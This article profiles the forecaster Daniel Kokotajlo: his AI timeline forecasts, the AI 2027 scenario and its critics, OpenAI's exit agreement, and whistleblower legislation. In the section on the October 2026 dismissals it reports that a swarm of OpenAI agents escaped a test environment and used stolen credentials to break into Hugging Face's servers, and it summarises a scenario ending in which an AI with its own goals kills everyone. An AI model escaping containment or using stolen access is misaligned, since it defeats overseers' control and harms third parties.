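# Daniel Kokotajlo's X account on AI timelines, AI 2027 and whistleblowing

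## The account, its author and the terms he uses

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecasts the development of artificial intelligence. He worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 to 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He posts on X as @DKokotajlo. He has used the account to say when he expects advanced AI to arrive, to defend and revise *AI 2027* (a scenario of rapid AI progress that he and four co-authors published in April 2025), and to describe the exit agreement that OpenAI asked him to sign.

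Kokotajlo came to forecasting from philosophy. After a bachelor's degree at Notre Dame, he went to graduate school at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he received a master's in 2017. According to his LessWrong profile, he left the doctorate for AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk and then to OpenAI. The AI Futures Project describes his work at OpenAI as governance research on scenario planning. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says that forecasting AI was part of the job, and that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026, gives his start date at OpenAI as early 2022 in one entry, which quotes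 him, and late 2022 in the next.

### What he posts, and where the argument stands

The account had about 31,000 followers in June 2026, including staff of the leading AI companies. It is probably newer than much of the work it promotes. The link-sharing site Digg lists its account number as 1726760827452350464, which suggests it was created around 21 November 2023, because X bases these numbers partly on the time of creation. If that date is right, Kokotajlo opened the account while he still worked at OpenAI, more than two years after he wrote his best-known early forecast, the 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like".

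He regularly posts threads announcing longer documents, replies to critics, and first-person statements about what he has seen or now believes. Most of his reasoning is elsewhere. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, under the name kokotajlod, he refers readers to LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, for most of his work. Since 2025 the longer forecasts have appeared on the AI Futures Project's blog, for which he lists over 29,000 subscribers, about as many as follow him on X.

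The AI Futures Project's January 2026 clarification reproduces two of Kokotajlo's posts from 2025. In one, from August, he said he had talked about timelines with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, recommended what Greenblatt had written, and put his own median at around the end of 2029. He pointed to a footnote in Greenblatt's text for the difference between their numbers, which the post itself does not explain.

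In November he agreed that events were running somewhat behind *AI 2027* and gave his view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". He put numbers on that uncertainty at the end of December, in the post that launched the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of when AI will reach various levels of ability. He gave about a 9% chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence) would arrive by the end of 2026, and about a 6% chance that it still wouldn't exist in 2050. He also said that his intuition favoured earlier dates than the model did, and explained why he was mostly going with the model. A reply on X is too short for this much explanation, so an X post is better evidence of what he believed on a given day than of his reasons.

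### The milestones, in order

"AGI" is a loose word, and the looseness can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The project therefore mostly works with narrower milestones. In the order in which its model expects them, the main ones are these:

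- Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it by a choice: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This AI can do all of AI research and development. A company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.
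- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence. It is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project gives "much better" a size: the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but his own forecasts still place AC in the future. AC depends on whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI, not on how much of the code AI writes. As long as people still choose what to build, catch errors and solve the hard cases, a company might keep its engineers even if they write very little code. Even at AC, engineers working with AI could still do better than AI alone.

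*AI 2027* used an older and somewhat more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. To reach it, an AI must match the output of a hypothetical AI company that has thirty copies of each coder, all as good as the company's best coder and working thirty times faster. Forecasts made in 2025 for the superhuman coder and in 2026 for AC therefore refer to different events.

AC and SAR differ in what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Faster coding alone does not get a company to SAR, because experiments need computing power and someone has to decide which ones to run. The definitions get harder to apply from SAR onward, because TED-AI and superintelligence cover nearly all cognitive work, while the model mainly tracks AI research. The project describes its translation from one to the other as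 very rough.

Where the charts in the project's 2026 updates use "AGI", the term means TED-AI. Kokotajlo's older statements are less consistent. The history of his views in the January 2026 clarification combines forecasts for machine parity with humans, a "point of no return", and the year when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely. These events are related but would not necessarily happen in the same year.

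### Time horizon

Much of the argument over dates relies on *time horizon*, a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a person with relevant expertise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR's researchers measured it. They timed people on a collection of software and research tasks, recorded how often AI models succeeded on them, and fitted a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if a model nearly always completes tasks that take a person ten minutes, completes half of those that take two hours, and almost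 never completes a two-day task, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports, is shorter because the model has to be more reliable.

The 2025 paper put o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, at around 110 minutes, and found that the figure for frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes six and a half doublings. That would take nearly four years at seven months per doubling, but a little over two years at four months, which was Kokotajlo's estimate of the current pace in the spring of 2026.

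In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo called this trend the best single source of evidence available, but he also listed its problems. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC. He asked whether a month at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years. The people METR timed on the longer tasks also seem to have been more skilled than those it timed on the short ones, and a quirk in the curve-fitting means that a model can get better at some tasks and receive a lower score. He guessed that these flaws in method made little practical difference. The unknown time horizon for AC is a serious problem, because the trend can't be used to predict a date without it.

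Time horizon can also be measured only up to a point. Longer tasks cost more to build and to time, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already succeed on most of it. For forecasting AC, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer it because it is clearer what level of uplift corresponds to AC, and because the trend in uplift looks closer to a plain exponential. They grant that time horizon is easier to measure.

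### Median year and most likely year

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years, but a post on X usually has room for only one number. That number might be the *median*, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened, or the *modal year*, the single most likely year. The two differ in the invented forecast below.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
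|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25%, spread evenly | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027, and the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully give either year, while also thinking there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. The median is later than the mode because AI could arrive decades after 2027 but can't arrive before today.

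If 2027 passes with no arrival and no other news, the remaining probabilities must again add up to 100%, so each grows by a quarter. The modal year becomes 2028 and the median moves to the end of 2032. The headline date has slipped by more than two years, even though the forecaster's view of how hard the problem is hasn't changed.

Several newspapers made a similar mistake about Kokotajlo's forecasts. In a note dated 22 November 2025 in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The newspapers nevertheless compared the old modal year with a newer median and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project objected, naming the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The Washington Post had taken its newer figure from one of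 Kokotajlo's posts on X. The same articles presented the default output of the project's website as his view, though it was based on the estimates of his co-author Eli Lifland.

The project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year. People were bound to remember the year in the scenario's title. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later during 2025, though by less than the headlines suggested.

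### Testimony, predictions and forecasts

In his Senate statement, Kokotajlo says, within a few sentences of each other, why he left OpenAI and that he sees about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028. His posts also mix personal testimony with forecasts, and the two need to be checked in different ways.

Kokotajlo's reports of what happened to him and what he saw at OpenAI can be checked against contracts, emails, other employees' accounts and the company's own admissions. His motives for resigning are harder to check, though it would count against him if his explanation had changed over the years. Reporting truthfully on a contract in 2024 does not make someone good at forecasting 2028. Outsiders also cannot check some of the evidence behind his forecasts. In December 2025, for example, he mentioned private information that had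 pushed him towards earlier dates.

Predictions are easiest to check once their date has passed, provided they were specific and someone kept the original wording. "What 2026 Looks Like" covers 2022 to 2026, and *AI 2027* describes its early period in enough detail to compare with events. But Kokotajlo himself evaluates "What 2026 Looks Like" in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and his own organisation grades *AI 2027*. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues estimated that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Even honest self-grading can leave a lot of room for choice, so a score from someone with no stake in the result would be worth more.

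In November 2026 Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil on a podcast. According to the summary in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. For simplicity, we can treat Kokotajlo's estimate as exactly 50%. If it happens, the evidence favours him over Erdil by a factor of 2.5 (50 divided by 20). If it doesn't, the evidence favours Erdil by a factor of 1.6 (80 divided by 50). Either result should shift an onlooker's opinion of the two men, but neither would show that one of them had been foolish. Patel also writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", but doesn't specify whether that is a median, a most likely year or something looser.

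In the meantime, underlying trends can strengthen or weaken the case for the forecasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said that AI revenue growing fourfold or more during 2026 would point to earlier dates, while growth of twofold or less would point to later ones. He also wanted better data on coding uplift. Such tests are limited because, since August 2026, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a milestone comes late because governments or AI companies slowed development, the delay by itself will not count against the forecast.

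## His testimony on OpenAI's exit agreement and the campaign for whistleblower rights

When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising it. He refused, expecting to lose his vested equity, the stake in OpenAI he had already earned as pay. Outsiders can check this part of his record unusually well because OpenAI's own documents leaked a few weeks later.

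### How the agreement worked

Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. It forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

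*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post co-written by Adam Scholl, quotes the main clauses. The employee promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and to make no derogatory statement "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". An employee who broke these promises would owe OpenAI for all resulting damage, with no upper limit.

Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May with some of the leaked papers, describes how OpenAI got people to sign. The company told departing employees in a separation letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When employees asked for more time to get legal advice, the company resisted, and warned one of them that not signing "could impact your equity".

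One former employee still declined to sign and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that if he didn't sign, he would be shut out of all future tender offers, which are share sales that the company arranges. Staff of a private company can't sell their shares on the stock market, so they have to wait for these offers. The former employee would still own his equity but might never get any money for it.

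Companies often pay departing staff extra for signing such agreements, but OpenAI offered people only what they had already earned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism much more effective. Scholl's post estimates that over 500 people may have signed. Since they couldn't say they had signed, outsiders could easily take their silence to mean they had no serious complaints. Kokotajlo could talk about the agreement because he had never signed it.

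Some former staff interpreted the contract less strictly. Beth Barnes, who signed it and later led METR, had assumed it didn't cover reasonable or factual criticism, and lawyers have since told her it is probably unenforceable. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over people's careers did more to keep researchers quiet. But even an unenforceable contract can deter people who don't want to challenge it in court.

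### Kokotajlo's word and the documents

Kokotajlo's posts about his resignation in April did not mention the exit agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. (AIWI is not a neutral source, since he backs one of its campaigns.) In May, he described his refusal to sign in LessWrong comments, replying to the user simeon_c, who had suggested that funders reward him for it. He wrote that the equity would probably have been about 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed when asked that they had $15 left for every $85 they gave up. News outlets later put the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

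He also said in those comments that he was "still not completely free to speak", because the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI still applied. He had only avoided new obligations when he left. He wanted to be able to criticise the company in the future, but he wasn't sure yet what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it.

Kokotajlo gave his fullest account of the exit agreement in an X thread on 4 June 2024, which *OpenAI #8* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces. He says the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak up later mattered more. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

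The leaked papers back up his account of the ban on criticism, the threat to vested equity and the 60-day limit. They can't confirm his family's finances or his motives, though the reason he gives for leaving has been consistent. Piper quotes him as having quit over "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and he gave the same reason in the June thread. That September, his former colleague William Saunders gave the US Senate a similar reason, testifying that he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024).

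He also wrote in the thread that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and was disappointed that it "never made this pivot". He told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little changed. This is his recollection of a private conversation, and the exit papers are not evidence for or against it.

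### Altman's reply and OpenAI's reversal

Altman responded on X the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Four days later, the second Vox report made this harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Under these papers, former employees lose their vested equity if they don't sign a release within 60 days. The company can also cut a dismissed employee's equity to zero and choose who may take part in tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter that set out the 60-day condition. Kwon told staff that the provision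 dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. When Vox asked how such clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress but did not directly answer.

AIWI goes too far when it presents the Vox report as evidence that Altman knew about the provisions, because people do sign long legal documents without reading every clause. His signature makes him responsible for the provisions whether or not he knew about them. Kokotajlo was more careful in June, when he said he found it concerning that leaders who had signed off on the policies "claim they didn't know about them".

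By 22 May OpenAI had told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former staff from the existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. In some of the emails that followed, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, was released from the ban on criticism. He then realised that he might still be forbidden to mention that the ban had existed, and wrote back to ask for permission. Scholl counted only five people who had publicly reported a release, but Piper was confident that OpenAI had widely retracted the contract, because about half a dozen former employees she already knew all told her that they were free of it.

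Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity. OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to Mowshowitz, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo for free, wrote of the company restoring his equity. The dates may explain why the two accounts differ. Sixty days from an April departure would have run out on 31 May at the earliest, and OpenAI reversed its policy before then, so the loss Kokotajlo had accepted probably never took effect.

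His influence on the reversal is fairly well documented. Piper's first report named him as someone who had given up a huge sum to avoid signing. AIWI, citing a later interview with Piper, says OpenAI contacted him within three hours of publication. His contribution to the reporting is less clear. Piper had seen the agreement, and AIWI notes that she has not confirmed the popular theory that his LessWrong comments prompted her investigation.

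### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo's June thread ended by pointing readers to an open letter published the same day, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The letter argues that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems that the public doesn't, and have only weak obligations to share it. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from sharing it themselves. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated, so an employee could see something dangerous that broke no law.

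The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
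4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then, they should remain free to go public.

Thirteen people signed the letter. Four were current OpenAI employees and seven were former ones, including Kokotajlo. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had previously worked there. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

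OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to AIWI, she also mentioned an anonymous staff hotline, which had opened in April, and a new board safety committee. She did not address the four principles individually.

The signers revealed very little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times article about the letter, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft initially denied this. Platformer suggested that the signers' agreements with their employers might explain why they said so little. That may well be right, but readers can't tell whether the signers were withholding information or had nothing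 more to reveal.

### The case against a broad right to disclose

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He argued that leaks from leading AI companies could be dangerous, and that its fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He thought it would have been enough to ask for the right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. He also expected the letter to backfire. AI companies had let staff talk publicly about catastrophic risk on the understanding that staff would keep company secrets, and he thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might publish what they heard.

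Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered the last point from experience. Her colleagues had asked for her views on the ethics of upcoming launches, knowing she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. That is evidence that safety staff can object without being shut out. But she was describing objections inside a company, while Achiam was mostly worried about leaks.

Hilton, another signer, defended the fourth principle more directly. OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments, and an employee who discovered that it had broken one could either complain to OpenAI itself or go public and risk being fired and sued. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also signers, said the aim was to get companies to build a good internal process, which they might not do if there were no consequences for failing to.

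Achiam's "carte blanche" is too strong, since the letter calls for staff to use an adequate process first if one exists. But it doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate, and where none exists it leaves the decision to the employee. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far, and would have preferred a regulator that could receive secrets in confidence. He also distinguished between firing people who leak, taking their equity and suing them, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue.

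Kokotajlo's case mainly supports the first principle. OpenAI had threatened to take pay he had already earned unless he gave up the right to criticise it, and few people defended that once it was public. His case supports the fourth principle less strongly, because he criticised the company while still accepting his duty of confidentiality. If Barnes is right that confidentiality silences people more than non-disparagement clauses do, OpenAI's reversal in May removed the smaller obstacle to speaking out.

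### From an open letter to legislation

Kokotajlo next campaigned for regulation. In 2024 he signed a letter to Gavin Newsom, California's governor, criticising OpenAI for opposing SB 1047, a state bill on the risks of advanced AI. The Decoder reported that he was disappointed by the company's position but not surprised. The bill included protections for whistleblowers, but Newsom vetoed it that September.

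In October 2024 Kokotajlo wrote an article for TIME with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047. They proposed four transparency measures for AI companies: whistleblower protection, and disclosure about their models' capabilities, the goals they train models to follow, and their arguments that the models are safe. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a major bill, so their joint proposal suggests that whistleblower protection was one of the less divisive ideas in AI policy.

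In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to the authorities. Five senators then wrote to Altman about the agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley sent his own letter in August, and in May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would protect employees who report AI risks or security flaws in good faith, even if they had signed an agreement not to. They could take their case to federal court instead of private arbitration, and could win double back pay. The bill was still before Congress when AIWI described it in the first half of 2026.

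California acted faster, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026. AIWI praises the law for protecting people who reasonably believe there is a danger, even if they turn out to be wrong, and for shifting the burden of proof to the employer. Its protection is narrower than the Right to Warn signers had asked for. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may not be covered. It protects reports to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but gives no general right to tell the public.

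AIWI says that the Right to Warn case influenced both measures. The evidence is strongest for California's SB 53, which builds on an expert report, commissioned by Newsom, that refers to the letter's demands. Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, shares the credit for that with the twelve other signers. AIWI also shows that Grassley asked OpenAI about its agreements before he introduced the federal bill, which makes some influence plausible but doesn't establish how much.

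Companies also changed some of their own rules. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. AIWI's main worries are that the policy's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and that the process may not be independent enough of the company's lawyers and executives. In June 2024, Anthropic began removing similar non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements.

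### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees and Mission Advisory Council, and wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

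In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

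On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a serious breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had shared or which policy they had broken.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share more than the job allows, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose views it dislikes. The Right to Warn letter's third principle would let staff take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, such as METR, but it makes an exception for trade secrets, so it doesn't settle which happened here. SB 53 may not help the three either, because it protects reports to certain authorities, which don't include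 private evaluators.

In 2024, outsiders could use the exit papers to test Kokotajlo's account against OpenAI's within days. To judge the 2026 dispute the same way, they would need to see the messages to METR and the policy that OpenAI says the researchers broke.

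## AI 2027 compared with what happened

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an essay he posted on 6 August 2021. In it, he wrote a history of the next five years of AI. He described 2022, then described 2023 as if his account of 2022 had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected events to depart from his account quickly, and he challenged anyone who held that against him to produce an equally detailed forecast from 2021 that had done better.

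Several of his predictions came true. He wrote that companies would turn large language models into chatbots and that the hype would be "insane" by 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He predicted a fight between the United States and China over computer chips, with export controls. He also wrote that in 2025 developers would be less interested in making models bigger than in making them "run longer" before answering, which fairly describes the reasoning models that OpenAI and others released from late 2024.

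The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists three missed predictions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as predicted. AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022, not in 2025. The predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened by April 2025.

In the first two cases, events came sooner than Kokotajlo had expected. The propaganda miss is larger than its place in a list of three suggests, because predictions about propaganda and censorship fill much of the 2024 and 2026 sections of *What 2026 looks like*, including an internet split into four territories with their own censorship. Kokotajlo also expected chatbots' rapid user growth to end in 2024, which Alexander doesn't mention. Alexander was promoting the sequel, so his verdict ("He got it all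 right", followed by the exceptions) is generous. Still, very few people had written down predictions this specific before ChatGPT.

### What AI 2027 predicted

Kokotajlo published the sequel, AI 2027, on 3 April 2025 with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a crisis might unfold, and on comments from over 100 readers. They said that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not a recommendation.

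The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which speeds up its AI research and leads to better AI researchers, which speed it up further. AI passes human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by about the end of the year. Meanwhile China steals the leading American model, and both governments cut corners on safety for fear of losing the race.

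AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the two countries keep racing, and an AI with goals of its own eventually kills everyone. The authors finished this ending first, then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises. In that ending, humans keep control of AI, but only a small group of them holds it. In Alexander's summary of the good outcome, power passes to a few technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

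### The critique of the timelines model

AI 2027 came with supporting research supplements, including a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The most detailed criticism of that model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist who examined the code as well as the write-up.

One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon into the future. It started at 15 minutes, with a first doubling that took 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all the doublings together is then:

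4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then regardless of where it starts, even for an AI that can only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

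A curve like this can still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, as titotal grants. But the authors needed evidence for this particular curve, and METR had only 11 data points. To show how little the data narrowed the forecast, titotal fitted two other curves to them, both faster than exponential. They matched the past about equally well, and better than the curves in the authors' model, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

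The authors preferred another version of their model, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

Kokotajlo shared a graph on X and wrote that a new model's result "was consistent with AI 2027's controversial superexponential prediction", while warning that it was far too early to tell. The curve on the graph did not come from the timelines model. The team had drawn it separately, making each doubling 15% shorter than the last instead of 10%, so that it would reach the superhuman coder at about the time the scenario required. A new result that fit this curve was therefore not much of a test of the model.

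Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo in a comment on the critique. They gave titotal a $500 bounty and agreed that the graph did not show a typical run of the model. They also dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth after titotal pointed out that it favoured slower growth. They promised to explain that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement.

They still defended the curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so later doublings should be easier. They also said that even someone who completely rejected this idea but accepted the rest of the model should estimate more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

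Lifland had put a revised model on the website shortly before the critique came out. It treated the 10% figure as uncertain, and its two versions gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder. In July he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, according to the AI Futures Project. The project replaced the model with its AI Futures Model in December.

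Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the substance of the critique but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That seems right for some of the smaller complaints. The main ones are sound, and they show that the model was weak evidence for the forecast. They do not show that the forecast was wrong, or even that the model was the reason it was so early. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since 2022. When he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, he mainly credited the argument that Lifland and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the model's preferred version. So the modelling had made him slightly more cautious. But the graphs mostly reflected the forecasters' own judgement, so readers who took them as independent support for it were largely mistaken.

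### The argument over the title

In November 2025, Kokotajlo agreed on X that events were running behind the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project, he added, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, objected to the title. A document called *AI 2027* looks like a forecast for 2027, and many people had read it as one.

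Kokotajlo replied that 2027 had been his median when the team began writing in mid-2024. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and both had since moved later as evidence came in and the model improved.

The team's statements from the time support him. Alexander introduced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, but the team had kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, and also "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander and others on the team expected things to take longer. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about one chance in five that things would move at least that fast.

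So Kokotajlo already had the later median before his modal year began to look too early. But the critics were right about the title, because most people who hear of a scenario never read its footnotes, and AI 2027 only mentioned there that its authors' medians were somewhat later. The trouble of changing a title is a poor reason to keep a year that most of the authors thought too soon. They published a clarifying note on 22 November, more than seven months after the scenario came out.

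Marcus has also called the scenario a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The scenario is written as fiction, but it gives many figures for specific dates, and those for 2025 can now be checked.

### How the authors graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gives progress on each measure a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

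OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI only reached that level in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so the multiplier is roughly a third.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
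| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

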